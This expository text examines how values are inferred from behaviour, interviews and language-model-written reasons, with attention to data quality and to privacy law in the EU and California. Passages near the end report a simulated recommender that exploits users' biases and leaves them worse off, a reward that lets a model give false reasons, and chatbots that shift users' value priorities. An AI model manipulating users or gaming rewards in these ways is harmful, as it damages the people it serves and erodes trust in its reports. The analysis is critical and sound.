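A woman who says she acted from thrift may care about having money left at the end of the month, staying out of debt, or not wasting things. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, try to capture such differences by asking people which criteria they pay attention to when they choose. They define a value as a set of criteria that people often use together, leaving out those that are merely useful for making the choice. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may want it to be open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion reflects something the person cherishes.

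The interviewer was a chatbot built on GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model. It usually began by asking what the person paid attention to when making choices based on a particular value. If someone answered with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot could ask what good the rule was meant to protect. It could also ask for a story about a time the person had lived by the value, or about someone they admired for it. The chatbot then wrote a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of what the person paid attention to, and the person could edit the card until satisfied.

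Klingefjord and colleagues tried this on 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot and discussed how it should respond. The requests concerned a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent who wanted a ten-year-old to do his homework, and the weapons used by the rioters of January 6th. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a card, including some who had begun with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder".

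Participants also read stories, written by GPT-4, about people who moved from one value to another, and judged whether each person had become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph" with 85 values and 100 links, each pointing to the value that most participants considered wiser in a given context. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants said the process had represented them well, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position.

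Asking about attention is sensible, because people seem to be better at reporting what they attended to than at reporting other influences on their choices. But the participants described how a chatbot should advise someone else, which may differ from how they make decisions themselves. Their approval of the cards is also weak evidence that the cards were accurate, because of choice blindness, and a card written by a fluent chatbot may be especially easy to accept. The researchers acknowledge a similar worry that a persuasive story could sway the vote.

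When participants chose which values were wise to apply to their own scenario, they picked cards written for it 38.2% of the time and cards written for other scenarios 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalise to new situations. It could also mean that many cards describe things almost anyone would approve of in almost any situation. Such cards would do little to distinguish one person's values from another's.

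Later studies have inferred values from material that people produce for other purposes. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants saw a chart of the values that a language model had inferred from their earlier conversations with a chatbot, and discussed what the chart had captured and missed. In *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025), people played a role-playing game, which a language model then interpreted. A few days later, the players answered ten yes-or-no questions about privacy, such as whether they would scan a QR code on a flyer for half-price coffee, and the researchers compared the model's predictions with their answers. This is a stricter test than asking people whether they approve of their profile, because an inaccurate profile can still feel right.

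### Prompts in daily life

Experience sampling replaces one long interview with many short questions during the day. Some prompts arrive at random times, and others follow an event that a sensor detects, such as a turn of the dial. An event prompt reaches the woman while she may still remember what she was thinking, but it misses the evenings when she left the dial alone, which can be just as informative. Random prompts can cover those evenings, though most will arrive when she is not thinking about heating.

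*Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults* (Bouchan, Cardon and colleagues, 2026) reports on 626 adults in four European countries. For a week, participants received seven prompts a day at random times and up to ten more when a wristband detected sitting, walking or running. They had 15 minutes to respond, and answered 66.4% of the prompts triggered by the wristband and 61.4% of the random ones. The wristband sent its data only about every 15 minutes, so a question about a walk could arrive up to 17 minutes after the walk had ended. A thermostat that reported each change immediately would avoid most of that delay.

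Participants responded less often in the evening (58.1%) than in the morning (64.3%), and less often at weekends than on weekdays. This is a problem for a study of winter evenings. If the woman ignores the prompt whenever she is embarrassed about turning the heating up, her answers will make her look more consistent than she is.

The overall response rate of 63.4% was below average. Bouchan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 477 articles, apparently Wrzus and Neubauer's *Ecological momentary assessment* (2022), that found an average of 79%. A more recent meta-analysis of 23 studies, *Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment Among Patients With Cancer*, found almost the same average, 78.55%. However, it estimated that the rate in a new study could fall anywhere between about 49% and 93%, so the average is not much use for planning. Published rates may also be too high. Of the 48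 studies reviewed in *Participant Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment in Movement Behavior Research Among Adolescents*, 13 had dropped some participants from their analyses, often because they answered too rarely.

The evidence is mixed on whether people answer more often when they get fewer prompts. The same review found that people answered 91% of once-a-day diaries and 77% of prompts that came several times a day. *Compliance in Ambulatory Assessment Studies* (2021) examined 488 studies and found lower response rates in those with more prompts in total and more days. But *Compliance Trends in a 14-Week Ecological Momentary Assessment Study* reports that response rates were generally no higher in studies with fewer prompts a day or shorter surveys, and that experiments found the same. Comparisons between studies are hard to interpret, because researchers who plan a demanding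 schedule may also recruit keener participants or pay them more.

Another approach is to make each interruption very small. *Longitudinal User Engagement with Microinteraction Ecological Momentary Assessment (μEMA)* compared single-question prompts with sets of questions among 179 people. On the published totals, participants answered 80% of the single questions that reached them and 71% of the question sets, even though the schedule averaged about 59 single questions a day and 14 sets. If we also count prompts that never arrived, for example because a device was off, the advantage disappears, with people answering between 63% and 64% of both kinds.

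Asking is worth less if the woman sometimes misses the prompt. If she answers 63% of the time, the expected gain from one prompt falls from 0.30 to about 0.19, but every prompt interrupts her.

A careless answer is harder to detect than a missing one. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* describes people who stop reading the questions and either give the same answer to all of them or answer inconsistently. It also cites a small interview study in which people coped with months of prompts by answering quickly and drifted towards neutral responses. *Burden and Inattentive Responding in a 12-Month Intensive Longitudinal Study* (Wang, Hatzinger and colleagues, 2024) points out that earlier research focused on why people miss prompts rather than why they answer carelessly.

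Careless answers also make a question less useful. Suppose the woman taps one of two buttons at random 40% of the time and otherwise answers as before. Her answer is then right 74% of the time if her motive is the climate and 62% if it is thrift. The expected score after asking falls from 0.80 to 0.68, so the question is worth 0.18. An assistant that judged its prompts by response rate alone would miss the problem, because random taps still count as responses.

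### When asking changes the answer

Questions can also change what people do, which psychologists call the question–behaviour effect. If an app asks the woman every evening why she turned her heating down, she may start turning it down more often because the question reminds her, or because she wants to have a good answer. The log would then show a stronger commitment to thrift or the climate than she had before the study began. Researchers could check for this by leaving a randomly chosen group of households unasked and comparing their logs with those of the households that were asked.

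Thinking about reasons may also affect the choice itself. In 1993 the psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues reported an experiment in which students chose a poster to take home. Students who first analysed their reasons for liking or disliking the posters tended to choose different ones from students who didn't, and some weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice. The researchers attributed this to people concentrating on whatever is easy to put into words when they look for reasons. One experiment with posters can't show how often this happens with decisions about heating, but it suggests that it's better to ask people for their reasons after they have chosen rather than before.

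Value rankings can also change. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) cites a review of 25 experiments that tried to change people's value priorities, for instance by having them analyse the reasons for particular values. The effects were small to medium, and one 30-minute exercise still had a detectable effect four weeks later. Rahman and colleagues wanted to know whether people's priorities would also shift after an ordinary chatbot conversation that wasn't meant to change them.

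In one study, 200 American adults wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas, then completed a standard values questionnaire. For one dilemma, some participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the rest read a fixed text written by the same models. The chatbots were told to help people think without recommending a decision or promoting any value. Even so, participants who talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests, relative to social ones, than those who read the text. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, and came mainly from values such as power and achievement.

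By the next dilemma, which everyone handled without a chatbot, the difference had almost disappeared. Participants' ratings of the chatbots did not predict how far their priorities had moved, so asking people what they thought of a chatbot would not have revealed its influence. The experiment compared talking to a chatbot with reading, and did not test an interview about values. Even so, a ranking taken straight after such an interview may partly reflect the conversation. A chatbot could ask the woman about turning the dial down while she still remembers why she did it, and leave questions about her general priorities for another day.

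## The quality of behavioural records and recorded reasons

Real datasets have errors and gaps, although the examples so far have assumed that the heating log is accurate and the woman's answers are on file. Any claim about her values depends on a series of inferences that begins with an electrical signal, and a mistake in one affects all the later ones. Recorded reasons are scarce because people can explain only a small share of what they do, and some researchers now fill the gaps with reasons written by a language model.

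### From a signal to a value

The table follows one entry in the heating log from the signal to a claim about a value.

| Step | What the analyst concludes | What may have happened instead |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | The setting fell from 20 to 17 degrees at 21:02 | The sensor or its clock was wrong |
| Activity | Someone turned the dial down | A programmed schedule changed the setting |
| Person | The woman did it | Her partner did it |
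| Pattern | She does this on 27 evenings out of 30 | The log has lost the evenings when she didn't |
| Choice | She preferred this to the alternatives | She didn't know about one of them |
| Value | She cares about saving money | She cares about the climate |

Random sensor errors do little harm over a whole winter because they tend to cancel out. A constant error is worse. If the thermometer hangs above a radiator and always reads two degrees too high, the woman is sitting in a room at 15 degrees when the logged temperature is 17, and the analyst will underestimate the discomfort she accepts.

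Activity recognition means working out from signals what somebody did. Even good software can make many mistakes when the activity is rare. Suppose a program correctly labels 90% of manual changes but also labels 10% of automatic changes as manual. If a schedule makes 80 of every 100 changes and people make the other 20, the program will label 26 changes as manual, but the schedule will have made eight of those.

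Allowing for the possibility that someone else used a shared device can reverse a conclusion about motive. In the earlier calculation, the woman's answer and her response to cheaper gas together gave a probability of 0.46 that the climate was her motive. Suppose there is a 40% chance that her partner controls the dial, and that he would stop turning the heating down with probability 0.45 whatever her motive. The probability of stopping then falls from 0.7 to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.60 if her motive is thrift, and rises from 0.2 to 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.30 if it is the climate. The likelihood ratio in favour of thrift falls from 3.5 to 2, and the probability of the climate motive rises to 0.60.

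Missing periods matter most when the reason they are missing is connected with the behaviour. A router that fails at random loses typical evenings. But if the woman unplugs it to save electricity, the log may lose the evenings when she was most careful with money. Suppose the log covers 30 evenings and ten more are missing. If she left the heating up on all ten, she turned it down on 27 evenings out of 40, and the gap in expected return is about 0.7 instead of 2.2. If she turned it down on all ten, the gap is about 2.5. An analyst can't narrow this range without information or an assumption about the missing evenings.

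The log also leaves out options she never noticed, such as a hard-to-find menu setting that heats only the occupied room. An analyst who assumes that she rejected this setting will be wrong, as with the packet of peanuts the shopper never noticed.

More data can reduce some of these errors, but it can't correct a scheme that wrongly labels every lower setting as thrift.

### What digital traces reveal about values

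Researchers can test the whole process of inference by comparing values inferred from digital traces with values measured by a questionnaire. Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues (2017) did this in *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours*, with a sample of 7,633 people that closely matched the US population in age, sex, income and education. For a month, 5,008 of them shared their desktop browsing and 2,625 shared data from their phones. All of them filled in questionnaires about their circumstances, their moral views and Schwartz's ten values.

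Kalimeri and colleagues trained models to predict the questionnaire answers from the traces. The models predicted demographic facts well, but moral views and values less well. The researchers described the results as "still far from unveiling individuals' psychological fabric". Two earlier studies, one of word use on social media and one of Facebook likes, had also reported low prediction scores for values.

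One likely reason is that the same website can serve different values. People use energy comparison sites to find cheap tariffs or green ones. The questionnaires are also imperfect. The questions about care for others had a reliability of 0.76 on Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how consistent answers are with one another. If that figure is accurate, even a perfect measure of how much each person cared about others could correlate with the scores at only about 0.87, the square root of 0.76. Yao and colleagues found that people's questionnaire rankings of values poorly predict how they rank values in a concrete situation.

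Kalimeri and colleagues expected moral traits to show more clearly in what people write than in which pages they visit, and much of the later work uses text. *Whose Values?* (2025) describes a project that trained a model to recognise values in Reddit posts and used it to build profiles of 19,000 users from 11.4 million comments. Users with less similar profiles disagreed more with each other, so the profiles must contain some information, but this pattern across thousands of users could hold even if many individual profiles were wrong. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025), a thesis that measures the values expressed in online communities, presents its methods as a complement to surveys, not a replacement.

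People also express different values to different audiences. *Value Faces* (2026) examines this in 79 chat logs from 18 people, using Schwartz's values to describe how each person came across in each relationship. A standard questionnaire would have given each person a single profile. An analyst who had only one woman's chats with a friend who campaigns on the climate would get a one-sided picture of her values.

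*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh et al., 2025) describes a system that draws on a much wider record. It uses a language model to turn observations of someone's computer use, such as screenshots, into written statements about that person, each with a confidence level that later observations can change. For example, it might infer from messages with a friend that the user is preparing for a wedding. That describes what she is doing, but to conclude that she puts family before work, the system would have to take the same uncertain last step as the analyst of the heating log.

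In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this uncertainty by counting only values that people stated explicitly. They mainly studied the values that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, expresses in its answers, but they also used a language model to extract users' values from 308,210 conversations that called for subjective judgement. If a user planning a reunion said she wanted it to strengthen family bonds, the model could record "family bonds", but it was not supposed to infer a concern for poorer relatives from her interest in a cheap campsite.

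This cautious rule yielded no human values in 54.9% of the conversations. The most common values were authenticity (3.8% of all conversations), efficiency (2.6%) and clarity (2.2%). Some of these may describe the writing a user wanted help with. Someone who asks for a clear email doesn't necessarily treat clarity as a lasting standard in her life.

Huang and colleagues checked 80 conversations by hand and judged the extracted human values acceptable in 93.8% of them. But the reviewers could see the model's answer and reasoning, which probably made it easier to agree with it. The researchers also did not measure how often the reviewers agreed with each other.

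### A shopping log with reasons attached

In *OPERA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected actions and reasons together. They recruited 84 Amazon customers in the United States, partly through other participants, and asked them to install a browser extension and shop normally for four weeks. The extension recorded clicks, typing, scrolling and the contents of each page, including which clickable items were in view. Participants also completed a survey about their circumstances, personality and shopping habits, and some gave an interview. The researchers call the resulting profile a persona.

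When the extension detected certain kinds of action, it had an 8% chance of opening a pop-up that asked for a reason. The question depended on the action. After someone put an item in the cart, for instance, it asked, "Why did you decide to add this product to your cart?" After a scroll, it asked what the person was looking for.

Of the 84 recruits, 51 contributed at least one shopping session. The researchers published a full dataset and a filtered one.

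| | Full dataset | Filtered dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping sessions | 692 | 527 |
| Actions | 28,904 | 5,856 |
| Stated reasons | 604 | 207 |
| Reasons per 100 actions | 2.1 | 3.5 |

The full dataset therefore has a reason for about one action in 50. If every action had an 8% chance of triggering a pop-up, there would have been about 2,300 pop-ups, but only some actions could trigger one, and people may not have answered them all.

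Filtering removed about two-thirds of the reasons. The researchers dropped scrolling, which made up 66.5% of all actions, along with moving between pages and tabs, because language models handle such actions poorly. That makes sense for predicting clicks, but it discards evidence about values. A shopper who scrolls past ten products to find a cheaper one may reveal more about thrift when explaining the scroll than when explaining the click that follows.

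Other choices also affect what researchers can learn from the data. To protect privacy, the extension did not record the checkout page, so Wang and colleagues inferred a purchase when someone clicked a button such as "buy now" or "proceed to checkout". Someone who saw the delivery charge and gave up would still count as a buyer. They also discarded sessions with fewer than five actions. This removes accidental visits, but it may also remove people who reorder the same coffee every month in three clicks, whose habits are relevant to a study of values.

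Participants earned $5 for each week in which they completed a purchase session and gave at least two reasons, with a $10 bonus for four such weeks in a row. Paying for reasons is a sensible way to get more of them, but a careless answer earned as much as an honest one, and the payment may have prompted some purchases.

The pop-ups appeared soon after the action, but each covered a single click. An answer such as "I wanted to see the blue one" could be accurate without revealing anything about what the shopper values.

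### The test of removing reasons

Wang and colleagues gave four language models the history of a shopping session and asked them to predict the next action. To see whether the predictions got worse, they removed the persona and then "additionally removed" the earlier reasons. The condition labelled "without rationale" therefore seems to lack both, so we have to compare it with the condition that lacks only the persona to isolate the effect of the reasons.

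The table shows this comparison. The session outcome is whether the shopper clicked a purchase button at the end or left. It is scored with F1, which combines the share of predictions of each outcome that were right with the share of real cases the model found.

| Model | Next action correct, with reasons | Next action correct, without reasons | Outcome score with reasons | Outcome score without reasons |
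|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 22.06% | 21.28% | 58.47% | 51.17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.52% | 15.74% | 48.86% | 47.92% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.75% | 10.08% | 43.10% | 43.10% |
| Llama 3.3 | 8.31% | 8.76% | 33.21% | 34.19% |

Removing the reasons had mixed and mostly small effects in this comparison, although the paper says it "consistently" made performance worse across most models and measures, with some exceptions. Across four models and the four main measures, ten scores fell, five rose and one stayed the same. Only two scores fell by more than 2.5 points, both for GPT-4.1. Its outcome score fell by 7.3 points, and its score for predicting the type of action fell by 10.6 points.

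Even those two are weak evidence. The test had only 90 sessions, and GPT-4.1's outcome accuracy fell from 55.55% to 53.33%, a difference of two sessions. It also got seven fewer next actions right out of 902.

The test also can't show that reasons are useless. If the 90 sessions had their proportional share of the 207 reasons, the models' input contained only about 35, so removing them changed very little of it. A fair test would need many more reasons.

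### Reasons written by a language model

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, had data on far more behaviour but no recorded reasons for it. Their dataset, SHOPCART, contains 230,965 actions by 3,526 Amazon customers who had joined a beta test and agreed to data collection. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, the page and the action the customer took, and asked it to write a reason. They also gave it recordings of real customers thinking aloud while shopping, as examples. They then trained smaller models on the actions, with and without the written reasons.

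Training with reasons improved the predictions. The model that was best at predicting single actions got 17.26% exactly right, compared with 16.67% without reasons, and its score for predicting purchases rose from 26.92% to 33.86%. A smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, improved much more, from 9.31% to 15.77% on actions and from 4.73% to 33.99% on purchases.

*Customer-R1* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used the same method to fill the gaps in OPeRA. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was again shown what the shopper did and wrote a reason for each action that had none. A model was trained on these reasons and actions, then improved by reinforcement learning. The reward depended on whether the predicted action was right and the output correctly formatted, so the model could give a false reason and still receive the full reward.

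Their best model predicted 39.58% of actions correctly. They report that removing the reasons made the models worse under all four training methods, but this test again removed the persona as well. Under every method, models that lacked both predicted fewer actions correctly than models that lacked only the persona, by 3.3 to 13.6 points, but scored higher on the session outcome, by 2.9 to 11.8 points. These differences may be unreliable, because the paper gives two outcome scores, 66.29% and 75.85%, for what appears to be the same model.

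Lu and colleagues also report a gain from reasons on OPeRA, where their model's outcome score rose from 71.38% to 75.85%. *Customer-R1* gives the same two figures, but there the model with the lower score had neither reasons nor a persona. The gain may therefore come from the persona.

### Why a useful reason may not be the operative one

A reason can improve a prediction even if it isn't why the person acted. Writing "this one is cheaper and has good reviews" before predicting a click makes a model pick out relevant details from a long page, and those details may help even if the shopper chose the product for its picture. The models in these studies read a simplified text version of each page, so neither they nor the model that wrote the reasons could see the picture. In *Customer-R1*, removing the reasons also meant that the model wrote nothing before it acted, so some of the drop in performance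 may come from losing that step.

Suppose a language model writes "to save money" in the heating log beside every evening when the woman turned the dial down. A program trained on those entries could predict very well which evenings she would turn it down, and it would do just as well if the model had written "for the climate" each time. Programs trained on the two versions of the log would make different predictions only after something changed, such as the price of gas.

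The written reason can't tell the analyst which motive it was. When a model writes the reason from the action and the surrounding circumstances alone, it has no access to the motive, so for a given set of circumstances

P(u | v, a) = P(u | a)

where u is the written reason, v is her motive and a is her action. The probability is the same under thrift and climate, so the reason leaves the odds unchanged. An analyst who mistook a machine-written "for the climate" for the woman's own answer, and used the earlier reliabilities, would raise the probability of climate from 0.5 to 0.75 on no evidence at all.

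The model's guess does draw on what it has learned about people in general, but that knowledge belongs in the prior.

Training on machine-written reasons can become circular. One model writes a plausible motive for an action, a second model is trained to connect the two, and an analyst then asks the second model why people act as they do. The answer will repeat the first model's assumptions. If a researcher checks that answer against more machine-written reasons, they will agree even if both are wrong.

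In *Shop-R1*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) told the model that wrote the reasons that a customer who left the site had not found a product she wanted. But someone might leave because the doorbell rang, or because she decided she could manage without a new coat. The second explanation suggests thrift, but the instructions rule it out. A program trained on the results would learn that people who leave are dissatisfied with the products, and more sessions would not correct this.

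Zhang and colleagues used these reasons only at the start of training, then rewarded their model for being confident in the reasons it wrote. As they point out, people's own reports may omit unconscious influences, but a model's confident guesses are no better a guide to those influences. Removing the confidence reward lowered the share of actions predicted exactly only slightly, from 27.72% to 26.93%.

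None of these researchers claims to have found out why people shop as they do. Lu and colleagues say that their synthetic reasons are not meant to reproduce real thinking, and that they have not compared them with people's own reasons. They say anyone who needs to understand why users act should train on real recordings of people thinking aloud. Analysts who later reuse a dataset may not be able to tell synthetic reasons from real ones in the same column, so datasets should label the two separately.

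### Checks for a data collector

Asking the same question twice gives a rough test of reliability. A few days after the woman explains an evening, the app could ask her about it again, with the possible answers in a different order. If there are two possible answers and each reply is right with probability p, independently of the other, the replies will match with probability p² + (1 − p)². A match rate of 68% would then imply that 80% of replies are right. People often repeat their mistakes, though, so the true accuracy could be much lower, which makes a high match rate less informative than a low one.

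A held-out intervention tests whether the recorded reasons predict anything new. The collector sets aside the weeks after a price change, estimates the woman's values from the earlier data, and then predicts her behaviour in those weeks. If her stated reasons don't improve the prediction, they add little to the log. The same test can compare her reasons with machine-written ones.

A collector could test whether the content of the reasons matters by shuffling them between people who took the same kind of action. If the predictions stayed as good, the benefit would have come from having some text and not from anything particular to the person. *Customer-R1* reports a similar test for personas. Giving the model another person's persona lowered its accuracy from 39.58% to 28.94%, below the 37.80% it achieved with no persona.

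When annotators decide which value a sentence expresses, at least two should label the same sentences separately, before they see a model's answer. Even informed judges can disagree often, as the Dutch energy study found. The collector should also correct the agreement rate for chance. If two annotators each label a random 90% of the sentences "cost" and the rest "climate", they will agree 82% of the time.

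The last check is to ask the person. The woman can say whether she or her partner turned the dial, whether the change was automatic, and whether she knew about the setting that heats one room. On these early steps in the chain, her memory is likely to be more reliable than any software. Asking her to confirm that she values thrift is less reliable, because people readily accept flattering or plausible descriptions of themselves. The collector could show her two profiles, her own and one from another household, without saying which is which. If she can't pick out her own, her approval of it would be very weak evidence that it is accurate.

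## Privacy and consent

Many of the checks that make a behavioural record more accurate also make it more intrusive. For example, to find out whether a woman or her partner turned a dial, a data collector has to record who was at home. The values an analyst infers from the record can also be more sensitive than anything in it.

### What the data give away

A heating log for a whole winter shows when a household gets up, goes to bed and goes away. In a house that is usually empty until six, one afternoon of heating means little, but three weeks of afternoon heating suggest that someone is ill or has lost a job.

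Stated reasons reveal motives, and often information about other people. A customer who explains a week of high heating use by saying "My sister is staying while she has chemotherapy" also gives the gas supplier a medical fact about someone who may never have heard of the company. *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) describes an office worker called Bella who isn't wearing a mask. She can tell a colleague just that the office is safe, or add that masks give her eczema. The fuller answer is better evidence of why she isn't wearing one, but it discloses a health condition.

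Inferred values can reveal facts that nobody recorded or mentioned. If nobody in a household touches a switch between sunset on Friday and nightfall on Saturday, an analyst may conclude that its members are observant Jews. A wrong inference can do as much harm as a right one, and people can't correct an inference they don't know about.

### Contextual integrity

In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out contextual integrity, a theory that explains how a flow of information can be wrong even though the person shared every item willingly. The theory describes a flow by its subject, sender, recipient, type of information, and the condition on which the information is passed on, such as confidentiality. Settings such as medicine, friendship and work each have norms about which flows are appropriate. A flow that breaks the norms of its setting violates contextual integrity, even if sharing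 the same information was appropriate in another setting.

Suppose the woman lets her supplier record her gas use for billing, tells its engineer that she worries about debt, and asks its call centre about paying late. She chose to share each fact. If the supplier combines them into a profile of an anxious, thrifty customer and sells it to a lender, the recipient and the conditions of sharing have changed. The type of information has changed too, because the lender gets an estimate of her character rather than the readings and remarks she supplied.

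Nissenbaum argues that breaking an established norm counts against a practice, but that the practice may still be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the norm does. A supplier that used the log to notice a failed boiler in an elderly customer's home might have a good case. The theory gives less guidance where norms are unsettled, and people have had little time to agree on what a home assistant may infer. Another risk is that norms follow practice, so that constant recording comes to seem appropriate because it is common.

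### How knowledge of biases enables manipulation

A system has to know what people value to serve them, but the same knowledge helps it predict and influence them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that knowing people's biases is more dangerous than knowing their values. A system that knows only what a person wants must offer them something they want in return for their cooperation, whereas a system that knows only their biases can exploit those to get cooperation and give them nothing.

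They illustrate this with a simulated recommender that picks one video a day from 1,000 and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Each video has five features that relate to the user's preferences, such as genre, and five that exploit irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The probability that the user finishes the video is

exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between the video's tricks and the ones the user is susceptible to. Only the preferences affect how much the user benefits. A video is worth watching if Δ_R² is below 0.1, and otherwise the user would have been better off doing something else.

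In results averaged over 150 simulated users, a recommender that knew both their preferences and their irrationalities got them to finish about 77% of videos but left them about 2.4 units worse off. A recommender that always chose the video the user would most enjoy left them about 3 units better off, though they finished only about 46% of videos. Among the recommenders that tried to maximise viewing, the one that started with only the user's preferences did the least harm. As they learned from what the user watched, all of them moved towards leaving users 2.4 units worse off.

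The ranking of the dangers follows partly from Gorman and Armstrong's modelling assumption that users gain nothing from the tricks. The convergence is more informative because it suggests that hiding someone's biases from a system protects her only temporarily if the system keeps observing her and still has the wrong goal.

Combining behaviour with stated reasons creates a separate risk, because comparing them can show how a person's self-image differs from her conduct. A seller who knew that the woman acts to save money but likes to think she acts for the climate could give an ordinary cheap tariff a green name. He could not have learned from the log alone that this would work.

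Gorman and Armstrong recommend that systems learn values directly rather than first learning biases and then deducing values from behaviour. This recommendation is hard to follow completely because, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, a system that learns from behaviour has to assume something about people's biases.

### Consent and purpose in European law

Under the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, the European Union's main law on personal data, an organisation needs a legal basis to use such data. Article 6 lists six bases, including consent "for one or more specific purposes" and the need to perform a contract, such as a contract to supply gas.

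Valid consent is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, so a pre-ticked box does not count. Under Article 7 of the GDPR, the organisation must be able to show that the person consented, and must keep the request distinct from other matters in the same document. The person can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Withdrawal does not make earlier uses of the data unlawful.

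Purpose limitation requires an organisation to state why it is collecting data and not to use the data later for an incompatible purpose. If the original basis was a contract, Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists what to consider before a new use, including the link between the two purposes, the sensitivity of the data, the possible consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption. If the original basis was consent, the organisation must generally ask for consent again.

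Article 9 gives extra protection to special categories of data. These include data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Organisations may not use such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

Some values may be philosophical beliefs. In 2009 a British appeal tribunal held that a belief in man-made climate change, and in the moral duties that follow from it, could count as a philosophical belief under discrimination law. The ruling suggests that "cares about the climate" could be a more sensitive entry in a customer database than "likes to save money", although the tribunal wasn't interpreting the GDPR.

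### Sensitive facts that nobody stated

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered indirect disclosure in *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20). Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains that Lithuanian law required people who received public funds to declare their interests, and the authorities published the declarations online. The declarations included information about each person's spouse, cohabitee or partner, which could reveal the person's sexual orientation even though people were not asked about it.

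On 1 August 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that publishing data "liable to disclose indirectly the sexual orientation of a natural person" counts as processing special categories of data. The law firm Matheson, in *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, interprets the ruling as covering any personal data that may indirectly reveal information in one of those categories.

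Inferring a person's sexual orientation from a partner's name is straightforward, but inferring religion from heating data takes more steps and is less certain. The ruling does not settle how weak an inference can be and still fall under Article 9. If a remote possibility were enough, almost any record of daily life would need that protection. A workable reading would apply Article 9 once an analyst sets out to estimate religious or political values, but not to a supplier that stores temperatures only to calculate bills. Courts have not yet confirmed this reading.

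Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act of 2024 has banned two related practices. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may use AI to sort individuals by biometric data, such as their faces or voices, in order to deduce their race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation.

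Most value inference falls outside both bans, because thermostat settings, purchases and written answers are not biometric data. European Commission guidelines from 2025 treat the rhythm of someone's typing as biometric, but not what they type. An employer that used AI to detect frustration from typing rhythm would therefore break one of the bans. If the employer inferred political values from the text of messages, only the GDPR would restrict it.

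### Changes under negotiation

The Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR on 19 November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the draft, information would not count as personal data for an organisation that could not itself identify the person. National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026) reports that the EU's two data protection bodies objected because they thought this went further than the Court's rulings allowed.

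The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its own position on 21 October 2026. It would keep the current definition of personal data and add an article on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The same record could then be personal data for the organisation that holds the key, but not for an independent recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone. The campaign group noyb calls this a narrowing of the definition, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. Both accounts describe the same change. The definition's wording would stay, but a research firm that received heating logs under code numbers might be able to infer the households' religion without the GDPR applying.

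The Council also wants to make it easier to use personal data for AI without consent. Noyb says companies would be presumed to have a "legitimate interest", another of the six legal bases. People would keep a right to object, as Clubic's *EDRi* notes, but someone who doesn't know a company has her data is unlikely to exercise that right.

None of this is law yet. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. In mid-November 2026, the Parliament had still not agreed on its position.

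Another disputed change concerns the right to see one's own data. Drivers for Uber and Ola used this right to ask how the platforms' systems rated and paid them, and in 2023 a Dutch appeal court ordered the companies to disclose much of this information. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a trade union institute's study that concluded the amendments would make such cases harder to win. Access matters a great deal for inferred values because a person who can't see her profile can't dispute it.

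### California

The California Consumer Privacy Act is clearer than the GDPR about inferences. It defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends or attitudes. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that a business must disclose these inferences when a person asks for her data. A Californian with the same thermostat could therefore ask a large supplier whether it has labelled her as thrifty.

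But the law mostly relies on opting out. A business can usually collect data after giving notice, and customers who object have to tell it to stop selling or sharing their data. California has since gone further for employees. On 30 September 2026, it enacted a package of workplace bills that the law firm Dickinson Wright's *The Boss Is Watching. Now The Law Is Watching The Boss* (2026) describes as the first comprehensive rules on monitoring workers with AI.

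### Firms that record their workers

In April 2026 Meta told its American employees that it would record their keystrokes, mouse movements and occasional screenshots to train AI agents. It said in a memo that staff could help "simply by doing their daily work", according to Artvoice's *Meta Is Recording Its Employees’ Keystrokes And Mouse Clicks To Train AI*. Meta said it would not use the data to assess anyone's performance.

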